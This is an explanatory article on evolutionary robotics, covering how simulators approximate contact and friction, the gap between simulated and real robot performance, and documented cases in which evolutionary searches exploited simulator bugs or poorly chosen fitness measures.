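# Evolved robots and the physics that simulators leave out

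## Evolved robots, simulators and the reality gap

Evolutionary robotics is the branch of robotics in which engineers use an evolutionary algorithm to design part of a robot. The algorithm scores a population of designs, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. It may design the controller, which is the program, neural network or circuit that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands, or the morphology, which is the robot's body, including the shapes, materials and joints of its parts. Searching for both together is called co-design, and it takes a lot of computation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* that even a minor change to the body can make a working controller useless, so each new body typically needs its controller retrained from scratch.

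The algorithm uses a score, called fitness, to set whatever the engineers leave open. This score is its only information about what anyone wanted from the robot.

### One turn of the loop

A walking machine called Mantis makes a convenient example. It has six legs with three joints each, and Parker, Asaro and O'Connor (2026), in *Decentralized Evolution of Hexapod Gaits with Independent Leg Controllers*, evolved a gait for a simulated copy of it. They kept the body fixed. Each joint swings to and fro according to

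θᵢ(t) = Aᵢ sin(2πft + φᵢ) + Oᵢ

where θᵢ(t) is the angle of joint i at time t, Aᵢ is how far the joint swings, φᵢ is where in the cycle it starts, and Oᵢ is the angle it swings around. The frequency f is the same for every joint. Three numbers for each of 18 joints make 54, and those 54 numbers are the encoded design, or genome. At the start the program fills them in at random.

The program then scores the simulated Mantis by setting it down on simulated ground, driving its joints for 20 seconds and recording the furthest it gets from its starting point along one axis. That distance is the fitness. The formula contains no term for falling over, wasted energy or strain on the joints.

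The program picks parents for the next generation at random, favoring those that scored higher. It combines numbers from two parents into a new genome (crossover) and changes a few values (mutation). It then scores the offspring and repeats the process for 3,000 generations. Parker and colleagues keep a separate population of 50 controllers for each leg. They assemble a gait by drawing one controller from each population, then score all six by the distance the whole robot covers. Most experiments follow the same steps with a single population of complete designs.

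The evolutionary algorithm selects gaits by the distance they cover, with no check on why they cover it. A change that adds distance therefore tends to spread through the population, whether the distance comes from a better stride or from an error in the simulator.

### From real robots to simulated ones

The scoring can take place on a real robot or in a physics simulator, software that uses simplified equations to predict a robot's motion in small time steps (32 milliseconds for Mantis). Researchers have done both since the field began. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and the first robot experiments to the early 1990s. In one experiment of that decade, 200 generations of selection on real wheeled robots produced controllers that explored an arena and returned to a charging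 spot with about a tenth of their simulated battery charge left. Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 had evolved bodies and controllers but existed only in software. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip, part of a line of work that Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, count among the forerunners of their own physical robots. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved bodies and controllers in simulation and then 3D-printed the best. Recent co-design also mostly searches in simulation before building, but its machines are far more capable. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, used a statistical search method instead of an evolutionary algorithm to search simulated combinations of one-motor leg modules, then ran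 the resulting robots over grass, gravel and mud. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, evolved robot hands without assuming fingers or a palm, and *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) transfers a four-legged robot's body and controller directly from simulation to hardware.

Simulation prevailed mainly because evolving real robots takes so long. Eiben (2021) estimates in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that 1,000 candidates would take about 501 days if each robot took 12 hours to manufacture and one minute to test. If only the controller changed, and each new one took ten seconds to compute and load before the same test, 1,000 candidates would take less than a day. But 1,000 candidates are few. One run of the Mantis experiment needs at least 150,000 gaits of 20 seconds each, which would take the real machine about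 35 days of continuous walking, and Parker and colleagues did ten runs. The real Mantis has hydraulic joints and a 2.2-litre turbo diesel engine, and the nearly random gaits of the first few generations would mostly throw it about.

Breakage is a serious problem for smaller robots too. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, list unreliable hardware, poor batteries, damage to the robot and injury to bystanders among the reasons most researchers moved their scoring into software. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) adds that a robot wears down during the search, so later candidates are tested on a slightly different machine from earlier ones. A simulated robot does not wear out unless someone programs it to, and current simulators run thousands of copies at once. Guo and colleagues,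 whose robot hands have up to 25 joints, regard evolution without simulation as prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots.

### The reality gap

Simulators gain this speed by using approximate equations. Most treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid and reduce the contact between foot and floor to a few points with a simple rule for friction. Researchers transfer a design when they build it, or load it onto a robot, and run it in the world. Because of the approximations, a transferred design may behave differently than it did in the simulator, and this difference is called the reality gap.

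The reality gap can be wide even on a very simple problem, as an experiment in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) shows. The robot had four legs and eight motors, and its whole gait depended on two numbers. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. The best gaits from ten runs averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot. The standard deviation on the real robot was 425 mm, so some gaits must have worked tolerably and others hardly at all. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the loss to slipping feet, which the contact model handled badly, and to unstable gaits, in which a small prediction error quickly grows into a large one.

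An engineer who designs a gait by hand usually knows roughly what the simulator gets wrong and avoids gaits that depend on it. Nothing in the evolutionary loop steers the search away from those errors.

Evolutionary roboticists generally use "reality gap" for the difference in a robot's behaviour between simulation and reality. A more recent survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), reserves the term for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and calls the effect on a particular controller the performance gap. It defines the performance gap as |J_sim − J_real|, where J is the controller's expected score in each environment. For the average gait of the four-legged robot, this gap is 883 mm. Separating the two gaps is useful because an inaccurate model of slipping doesn't affect the performance of a robot whose feet never slip.

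Some of the gap may come from a faulty test of success rather than from the physics, a problem *Physical AI* (2026) describes as an objective gap. In its example, a robot pushes a part into a hole, and the program counts a success once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Fixing this requires rewriting the test rather than improving the equations for friction.

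### Artefacts and unmodelled effects

A simulator can be wrong by including something that doesn't exist in the real world or by leaving out something that does. These two kinds of error cause quite different problems when a search uses the simulator.

A simulator artefact is an effect that exists in the simulator but not in the world, such as energy that appears from nowhere because of a numerical error. If a navigation app's map shows a bridge that nobody ever built, a random traveller would seldom meet the error, but the app will route drivers over the bridge whenever that would save a few minutes. Evolution likewise picks out artefacts that raise a robot's score, and a design that relies on one fails when somebody builds it. Mouret and colleagues report that in many simulators robots bounce implausibly high when they hit the ground, and a search that rewards distance may well favour a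 bounce. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes a general tendency of the evolutionary process to exploit features found only in the simulator.

An unmodelled effect is present in the world but absent from the simulator or design model. Aljalbout and colleagues name wear, heat and the drop in a battery's voltage under load, among others. Such effects are usually a nuisance. When the voltage falls, for example, the motors weaken and the robot stumbles where the simulated one did not. But a design may also depend on an unmodelled effect. Similarly, the key to an old front door may turn only if you pull the door towards you and lift, because a hinge has sagged and a pin has worn. People find this trick by fiddling. They could not work it out from the locksmith's drawing, which shows neither fault, and a new lock made to that drawing would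 not need it. The trick works until someone rehangs the door. A robot or circuit that evolved on a physical device can depend on its hardware in the same way. It works, at least on the device where it evolved, but no simulation reproduces or explains what it does until somebody identifies the missing effect and adds it.

It would be a mistake to read every poor transfer as a sign of an artefact. One of the hands that Guo and colleagues evolved turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation and at 1.39 on average in the world, where it had to handle unfamiliar objects weighing from 16 to 687 g. Perhaps the controller had come to use something false in the simulated contacts. Perhaps the real motors and surfaces merely had flaws that the simulator omitted, or the real objects were harder to turn. The two speeds cannot settle it. (The hand was still almost twice as fast as the best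 earlier design, which managed 0.74, so a large gap need not mean a bad robot.)

### Where the scores come from

Which of these dependences can arise is largely a matter of where the fitness scores come from.

Parker and colleagues took every score from a simulator. Guo and colleagues did too, and they printed and tested several of their winners only after the search had finished, so the tests had no influence on which designs survived. Such a search is open to simulator artefacts, but its scores cannot reward a design for using an effect that the simulator's equations leave out.

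Evolution in hardware, which the circuit literature calls intrinsic evolution, runs every candidate on a physical device. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, did this with a four-legged robot that can lengthen its own legs. They ran eight generations of eight candidates three times, for a total of 192 tests of up to a minute each, compared with 150,000 or more in a single run for Mantis. Candidates can't rely on simulator artefacts, but every quirk of the robot and the room can affect their scores. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) calls this the only approach with the potential to bypass the reality gap completely, but adds that a discrepancy remains if the robot evolves in one setting and works in another. Nygaard's robot walked on a tether under motion-capture cameras, so a search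 on that robot fits the gait to those conditions.

Mixed scoring takes most scores from a simulator and some from hardware. Mouret and colleagues ran 40 candidates for 200 generations in simulation and, every 20 generations, put the candidate that differed most from the rest on the real robot, which gave roughly ten real tests to 8,000 simulated ones. They used the real tests to estimate how far the simulator could be trusted for each candidate, not to replace the simulated scores, and selected for that estimate alongside distance. Simulation and hardware can also be used in sequence. In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, controllers that had transferred badly from simulation kept evolving on the real robots and recovered within an hour. Eiben describes a closer combination, not yet common practice, in which simulated and physical robots share one genetic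 code and can have offspring together. A mixed search can in principle develop both kinds of dependence, and how much of each will depend on how often hardware tests affect which candidates survive.

All of these searches eventually stop, and someone can then test the winning design. Open-ended search has no fixed final goal and keeps producing new kinds of design or task. In the open-ended co-design that Wang and colleagues describe, the environments, including the terrain, evolve together with the robots. Such a search has no final design to test, and a simulator that accurately predicted how the early bodies moved may have to predict the motion of bodies its programmers never considered.

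Self-reconfiguring robots, which can adjust, add or rearrange their own parts while in use, raise a related difficulty after the search. The robot in Oslo that Nygaard and colleagues used is a modest case, with legs that extend from 550 to 670 mm at about a millimetre per second. The modules that Yu and colleagues built allow much more variety, since two fit together in 435 ways and five make hundreds of billions of different bodies, but a person has to bolt them together. A robot that could bolt its own modules together, and that kept whichever changes scored well on the job, would continue evolution in hardware outside any laboratory. Eiben proposes something close to this for populations of robots on seafloors, in caves and on other planets, where they would adapt to conditions that nobody knew in advance, without direct human oversight.

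## What physics simulators leave out, and how the error varies between designs

A physics simulator applies the same few equations to every robot in a search, but those equations model some bodies and movements much more accurately than others.

### One time step

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical simulator into three routines. The first computes how the robot would move if it touched nothing, given gravity and the robot's motors, masses and joints. The second, collision detection, finds the surfaces that touch or nearly touch and measures the gap between them. The third, the contact routine, computes the forces that stop those surfaces from passing through each other and that resist sliding. The simulator then updates every speed and position and repeats the three steps.

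For a block moving straight up or down, the update is

v⁺ = v + (F/m)Δt

x⁺ = x + v⁺Δt

where v is the block's upward velocity, x its height, F the total force on it, m its mass and Δt the length of the step. The plus sign marks a value at the end of the step. A jointed robot needs matrices in place of m, but the procedure is the same.

Suppose a 1 kg block is 1 mm above the floor and falling at 0.5 m/s, and the time step is 10 ms. By the end of the step, gravity alone would speed it up to about 0.6 m/s and leave it 5 mm below the floor. To end the step on the floor, the block has to average 0.1 m/s, so the contact routine pushes it upwards with about 50 N for the whole 10 ms. A real block would reach the floor after about 2 ms and receive a much larger force for a much shorter time.

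This is typical of how simulators treat contact. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock, and nobody can compute all that at the scale of a robot. As Beker and colleagues explain, contact models reproduce what contacts do and ignore how they do it. They require four things of each contact:

- gap ≥ 0: the surfaces may not overlap.
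- N ≥ 0: the normal force N, which acts at right angles to the surface, may push but never pull.
- gap × N = 0: there is no force across a gap.
- |T| ≤ μN: the friction force T is at most the friction coefficient μ times the normal force. If the contact slides, friction takes this maximum value and points against the motion.

These conditions are hard to solve together. Whether each contact sticks, slides or lifts off depends on the forces at the other contacts, and those forces depend in turn on what that contact does. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) add in *Contact Models in Robotics* that the exact problem can have infinitely many solutions. For instance, a robot standing on four feet can press them outwards against the floor with more or less force without moving.

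### How engines soften contact

A simulator's physics engine does these calculations. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), programmers developed the early engines ODE, Bullet and PhysX mainly for animation and games, where motion has to look right. MuJoCo and Drake came from robotics and put more weight on accuracy. All five replace the exact contact problem with an easier one.

Most physics engines let surfaces overlap a little. Pushing them apart in a single step can take a violent correction, so ODE and Bullet remove a set fraction of the overlap at each step, while MuJoCo uses something like a spring with a damper. Under Coulomb's law, the maximum friction force is the same in every direction, so the allowed forces form a cone. Many engines replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid, which makes friction stronger towards the pyramid's corners. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a simulated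 cube across a plane using the pyramid, it veered off its straight path.

MuJoCo and Drake keep the friction cone but relax the condition that links contact force to the gap. A sliding object then floats slightly above the floor, at a height equal to the friction coefficient × sliding speed × time step. With a coefficient of 0.6 and a speed of 1 m/s, the height is 0.6 mm for a 1 ms step and 6 mm for a 10 ms step. MuJoCo also adds some softness along the surface, so an object can creep under a sideways push that real friction would resist. Le Lidec and colleagues regard this softness as a numerical convenience with no physical justification. They note that researchers still disagree about whether the floating matters in robotics.

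Other errors come from stopping the calculation early. Bullet's usual method corrects one contact at a time, cycling through all of them, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, methods of this kind reached their limit on rounds and produced unrealistic motion. No robot has such an extreme mass ratio, but a co-design search could easily put a heavy trunk on tiny feet.

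Small simulator settings can also cause errors. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes simulated tests in which a robot puts an object in the right place, the physics engine throws it out, and the test is recorded as a failure. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection caused the problem, and reducing the threshold fixed it.

The size of these errors depends on what the robot is doing. Le Lidec and colleagues ran a simulated four-legged robot under several contact models. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, its feet mostly stuck, and the choice of model hardly affected its speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, its feet slid, and its speed under the simplified models differed significantly from its speed under the exact contact conditions.

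### A slope of 25 degrees

An engine can also have good equations and a wrong number in them. Put a block of mass m on a slope at angle θ, and write g for the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force of mg sin θ and presses it into the slope with mg cos θ. The block stays put as long as

mg sin θ ≤ μ mg cos θ, or tan θ ≤ μ.

With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the block stays put on slopes of up to about 31 degrees, and with 0.4, only up to about 22. The mass cancels out, so a lighter block slips at the same angle.

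Suppose a robot evolves in a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.6 and learns to climb a 25-degree slope, which requires a coefficient of at least 0.47. If the coefficient on the real slope is 0.4, the robot will slide even when it stands still, accelerating downhill at about 0.6 m/s² and travelling more than a metre in the first two seconds.

On level ground, the same mistake may do no harm. A slow gait whose feet never push sideways with more than 0.4 times the load on them will grip in both the simulator and the laboratory, but a faster gait that pushes with 0.5 times the load will grip only in the simulator.

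### Wrong parameters and missing effects

Someone who measures the slope can correct a wrong friction coefficient. A missing effect is harder to correct because the equations have no term for it.

Many of the effects that simulators usually omit occur inside the robot. Real legs flex. Gears have play, which lets a foot move slightly while its motor stands still. A joint may work loose or break under a load that the simulated joint would carry indefinitely. Heat and falling supply voltage weaken the motors. Outside the robot, air and water push on anything broad or fast. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) gives aerodynamics as an example of something hard to correct for in a simulator that does not implement it, especially with only a few real tests.

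A simulation of a robot made of rods and elastic cables can have both inaccurate parameters and missing physics. In *Morphology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated the robot's passive cables as springs with one fixed stiffness, about 300 N/m, chosen to match the real ropes. But the stiffness of the real ropes ranged from 242 to 643 N/m, and they lost energy as they stretched and relaxed, which a plain spring does not do. The simulation also did not fully capture friction or the delays in sensing and movement. The controllers still worked on the real robot, which rolled forward at about 0.26 m/s, so a simulator can leave out a good deal without ruining a design.

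Most simulators include sensor noise, so flaws in how they model it are easy to overlook. They usually add a separate random error to each sensor, which leaves out any correlation between sensors. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart, each with its own circuit board and battery, and read them once a second for a minute. The correlation between their fluctuations was 5% with a bulb one foot away, 85% with the bulb two feet away, and 98% in a darkened room.

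Whether sensors' errors are independent or shared can affect which controller works best. Averaging two sensors' readings reduces noise if their errors are independent, but does nothing about an error they share. Subtracting one reading from the other removes a shared error but makes independent errors worse. A controller evolved with the wrong kind of noise may therefore combine its sensor readings poorly. Meeden also pointed out that a physical robot might exploit information in these correlations that a simulated one never receives.

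To test this, Meeden evolved neural networks that kept a small wheeled robot facing a light while random turns disturbed it. Half the runs used independent noise in the simulator, and half used a mixture of independent and shared noise. Each run then continued evolving on the real robot. With 5% noise, the final real scores averaged 0.795 for the mixture and 0.763 for independent noise, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant immediately after transfer, and with 10% noise the two methods did about equally well. Shared noise seems to have mattered, but it accounted for only a small part of the reality gap.

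### Measurements against real objects

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each of three engines, they looked for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses. The remaining position errors averaged 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. Rotation errors averaged 16 to 22 degrees but varied widely. The engines reproduced most tosses well, but in a few, the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated one just slid.

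A tilt test, which is the slope calculation in reverse, gave a real friction coefficient of 0.18, but the values that worked best in simulation were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different value to make up for effects that its contact model lacks. If so, the best-fitting coefficient combines the table's actual friction with a correction for the engine, and using the true value would make the predictions worse.

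Acosta and colleagues also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both engines predicted the vertical motion of its body very well over the 50 ms around impact. They did worse when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, and the simulated robot twisted more sharply than the real one. This was probably because a real foot touches the ground over a patch that resists twisting, while both engines represented the contact as points. What a simulator leaves out also depends on the engine as well as the robot. Bullet had no built-in way to represent the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

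Newer engines still have these problems. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Isaac Sim 6.0, Genesis 1.12 and Newton 1.3 against motion-capture recordings of real objects in *GAUGE*. They used measured values for friction and other properties, left everything else at its default, and divided each engine's error by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of 20 trials. A result below one means the simulation was closer to that average than a typical real trial was.

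For a metal block sliding down a slope, Genesis had an error score of 0.58, Isaac Sim 0.61 and Newton 1.95. For the block on a turntable, Isaac Sim scored 0.17 and Newton 20. For a bouncing rubber ball, even the best engine scored 15.6. The ball's scores are higher partly because errors are scored relative to the variation between real trials, which was much smaller for bouncing than for sliding. But the best simulation of the ball also had nearly four times the absolute error of the best simulation of the sliding block.

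All three engines failed to reproduce Newton's cradle, a toy in which one swinging ball knocks another off the far end of a row. Isaac Sim transferred about a fifth as much momentum as the real toy and Newton about a quarter, while Genesis produced no valid run. A simple pendulum was easier to simulate, though in Genesis it ended with about 4% more energy than it started with. Results for soft materials were mixed. Isaac Sim and Newton both scored about 0.7 for stretching satin cloth, but no engine scored below 7.9 when the cloth bent or fluttered. When the experimenters stretched, sheared, twisted or bent a block of foam, the best engine for each movement still had an error at least ten times the real variation. No engine was best overall, which complicates a co-design search that may try stiff legs in one generation and soft ones in the next.

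These tests used measured parameters, and fitted ones would presumably have done better. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) reports that fitting MuJoCo's contact parameters to real data brought the simulated motion much closer to the recordings. A gap remained, which the paper attributes to limits of the contact model itself.

### One simulator, many errors

A simulator's accuracy varies with the gait, so no single figure can describe it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis had tried several engines by 2017 and found no notable gain in accuracy from any of them, but an ordinary engine could be surprisingly accurate for some gaits. On one four-legged robot, fitness in simulation and reality differed by less than 10% for good gaits that their search had selected partly for transferring well, but by over 100% for the gait that scored best in simulation. They propose that simulators report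 a confidence level with each prediction, and they expect it to be low for fast, dynamic movements and those that depend heavily on friction.

In that case the gait varied but the body did not. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, instead tested different wings with the same flapping motion. They evolved wings in simulation for high lift with low power and torque, then built 13 of them along with three designed by hand. Each took about two hours to assemble from carbon rods, steel wire and metallised film. A test rig flapped each wing five times a second and measured its lift.

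The simulator represented a wing as a row of flat blades with elastic joints between them. It computed the force on each blade from its movement at that moment. Rosser and colleagues measured complexity as

C = ½(B/Bmax + S/Smax)

where B is the number of blades, S is the wing's span, and Bmax and Smax are the largest values among all the designs. Each blade brings its own small error, so one might expect the gap to grow steadily with complexity. It did not, as a selection of the wings shows:

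| Wing | Complexity | Blades | Span (mm) | Simulated lift (g) | Real lift (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EV-A | 0.46 | 2 | 308 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| CD-B (best hand design) | 0.49 | 3 | 250 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| EV-C | 0.54 | 3 | 308 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| EV-E | 0.60 | 3 | 365 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| EV-G | 0.62 | 3 | 393 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| EV-H | 0.71 | 3 | 479 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| EV-K | 0.82 | 4 | 517 | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| EV-M | 0.92 | 5 | 526 | 13.9 | 4.4 |

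Several of the simpler wings produced more lift than the simulator predicted. The predictions were nearly right at a complexity of around 0.6, but beyond 0.7 real lift fell far short of them. The simulated ranking of the wings was also badly wrong. EV-C had the lowest simulated lift of the evolved wings but the highest real lift of any wing. EV-M had the highest simulated lift, but its real lift was less than half of EV-C's.

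Rosser and colleagues attribute the surplus to wake capture, in which a wing gains force from air disturbed by its previous stroke. Their simulator did not model this effect. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but they did not isolate the effect by experiment. They attribute the shortfall in the complex wings to small errors that compound from blade to blade. Length may matter at least as much as the number of blades, since EV-H still lost 10 g with only three blades, the same number as the successful EV-C, EV-E and EV-G. The data cover only 16 wings and one flapping pattern, so it is hard to say more, and there is little reason to expect a complexity of 0.6 to mark a turning point for other robots.

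The Autonomous Robot Evolution project found similar variation in 2024 among robots with different parts. Its search combined wheels, legs and sensors on 3D-printed bodies and scored each robot by the share of 64 floor tiles it visited in a small arena. The researchers compared six evolved robots with their simulated versions. In simulation, all six scored similarly, between 0.21 and 0.28.

On the real floor, the legged robots did better on average than the wheeled ones, though their results varied from run to run. The wheeled robots got stuck quite consistently on the small ridges between tiles. The researchers then tried 100 variations of each robot's controller on the real machine. Every robot improved, and the wheeled ones appeared to improve the most. A search that scored these robots immediately after transfer would probably have kept the legged designs, but it would have been more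 likely to keep the wheeled ones if their controllers were tuned on the real floor first.

### Why calibration may not carry over

Engineers with a single robot can reduce the simulator's error by calibration, adjusting the simulator until it matches recordings of that robot. When a search changes the robot's body, each new design may need different adjustments.

A simulator's error varies between designs partly because one fitted number often represents several physical effects. The best contact stiffness for Cassie was lower than for the acrylic cube, and Acosta and colleagues suggest that this reflects both the rubber on its feet and the give in the rest of the machine. A simulator calibrated this way treats flexing legs as soft ground. That may work well for Cassie, but doubling the length of a plain rod makes it bend eight times as far under the same load at its tip. A search that lengthens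 the legs therefore soon makes the calibrated value wrong, even if the feet and the floor stay the same.

Calibration also tests only the simulation parameters that affect the recorded movements. Cassie's feet did not slip in the recorded landings, so changing the simulated friction coefficient made little difference to the error, and the recordings could not show which value was right. If a later design skidded, its simulated motion would depend on a friction coefficient that the calibration had not tested.

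A correction fitted to one flapping-wing design can make predictions for another much worse. To match reality, Rosser and colleagues' simulator would have to multiply its lift by about 3.5 for the EV-C wing and by about a third for EV-M. Calibrating the multiplier on EV-C alone would raise the predicted lift for EV-M from 13.9 g to about 48 g, when the wing actually lifts 4.4 g.

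## How evolution exploits errors in a simulator

When a simulator overrates some designs and underrates others, an evolutionary algorithm can raise its fitness scores without producing better robots. Researchers have known this since at least the 1990s, but most fixed the bug, reran the experiment and never published what had gone wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, drawn from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. Because the paper presents a selection of "greatest hits", it is good evidence of how searches exploit errors but not of how often they do. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, by Karl Sims, links to a reel of outtakes from his experiments that shows some early cases.

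### Swimming by twitching

Sims's virtual creatures had bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. When Sims selected them for swimming speed, some moved quickly through the simulated water by rapidly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace the extra speed to the simulator's original method of numerical integration, the calculation that turns forces into movement. The method worked well for ordinary motion, but its errors could build up when something moved fast.

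The method was Euler's, which in its basic, explicit form takes the speed and the force at the start of each time step and treats both as constant until the end. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring is enough to show the problem. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its speed, h the length of the time step and f the number of bounces per second, and write ω for 2πf. One step then gives

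x⁺ = x + vh

v⁺ = v − ω²xh

The energy of the weight and spring, per kilogram, is

E = ½(v² + ω²x²)

and after one step it becomes

E⁺ = ½[(v − ω²xh)² + ω²(x + vh)²]

Multiplying out the brackets produces −2ω²xvh from the first and +2ω²xvh from the second, which cancel. What remains is

E⁺ = (1 + ω²h²)E

A real frictionless spring would keep the same energy forever, but the simulated one gains a little at every step, however short the step is. On a graph with x on one axis and v/ω on the other, the true motion follows a circle. An Euler step moves along the tangent, so it always ends slightly outside the circle, where the energy is higher.

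At 1 Hz with 1 ms steps, ωh is about 0.0063 and each step multiplies the energy by 1.00004. After a thousand steps, or one second, the energy has grown by 4%, which nobody would notice in an animation. At 10 Hz, ωh is ten times larger and its square a hundred times larger. Each step multiplies the energy by 1.0039, and after a second the weight has about 51 times the energy it started with. With the time step halved, the energy of the 10 Hz motion still grows sevenfold in a second.

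Water drains energy from a moving part, so slow swimming looked right. Suppose drag alone would make the energy fall as e^(−γt), where γ is the rate of loss. For a part swinging at angular frequency ω, each time step of length h then multiplies the energy by roughly 1 − γh + ω²h², so the energy grows whenever ω²h is greater than γ. If γ is 1 per second, the part should lose about 63% of its energy every second. With 1 ms steps, movements slower than about 5 Hz do die away, though more slowly than they should. Faster movements gain energy, and at 10 Hz the energy grows about nineteenfold in a second.

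Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, so these figures illustrate the error rather than reconstruct his simulator. But a controller that pushes a bent joint back towards the middle acts much like a spring, and a part that swings harder than its motors could drive it also pushes harder on the simulated water. A mutation that makes a twitch slightly faster gives the creature slightly more energy from the error, so evolution can reach the exploit through a series of small improvements.

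Programmers can avoid this error with little extra computation by using the speed at the end of the step to update the position, as with the falling block. The spring's energy then fluctuates but does not keep growing, as long as ωh stays below 2. Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the step length.

### Bad contacts and overflowing numbers

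Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in how the simulator handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, it flew into the air. After Sims fixed this bug and the integration error, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots whose bodies were collections of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by the number of cells. It used short steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as likely to become unstable, and long steps for bodies with few. The search reduced the robots to a few cells, and the long steps let the bottom cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact. When the simulator pushed the cells back out, it added energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated and drifted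 quickly across the floor.

A falling part can sink ten times as far into the ground in a 10 ms step as in a 1 ms step. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the spring's energy increases with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply up to a hundred times as much energy. Cheney's team raised the minimum size of a robot, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time step. The search could exploit the original time-step rule only because it changed the robots' bodies, and the number of cells in a body affected the step and therefore the accuracy of the simulation. If it had changed only the controllers, every candidate would have had the same number of cells and the same step.

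Contact bugs can also let robots get past obstacles. In the video game NERO, players train simulated robots that evolve during play, and they put up walls so the robots learn to walk round them. During the game's development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the game's engine, which the developers then had to work around.

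In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for the brake that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good score required a smooth stop with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. When the calculated force on the hook was too large for the memory set aside for it, the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999 miles. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no force for a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft, and gave it a perfect score.

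All of these errors occurred under conditions in which people had not checked the simulator. Sims's integration method handled typical motion, and Feldt's force calculation presumably handled typical forces. William Punch had the same problem in chemistry when he used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Physicists had supplied a well-tested formula for the forces between the atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space, where the formula gave a very low energy. The physicists ruled that out, but the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

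### Faulty physics and faulty goals

Sims's first attempts to evolve walking also went wrong, but the fault was in the fitness measure rather than the simulator. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults, which kept them moving for longer. A real tower of blocks would fall much as the simulator predicted, whereas a real version of one of the twitching swimmers would have been far slower than the simulated one. To correct the measure, Sims let each creature settle to the ground before he started to measure its speed.

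Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, and he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few grew into tall towers and stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better. They had a few heavy blocks on top of a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved lens system that performed twice as well as earlier designs but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. A better simulator would not have prevented these results, because the flaw was in how the designs were scored.

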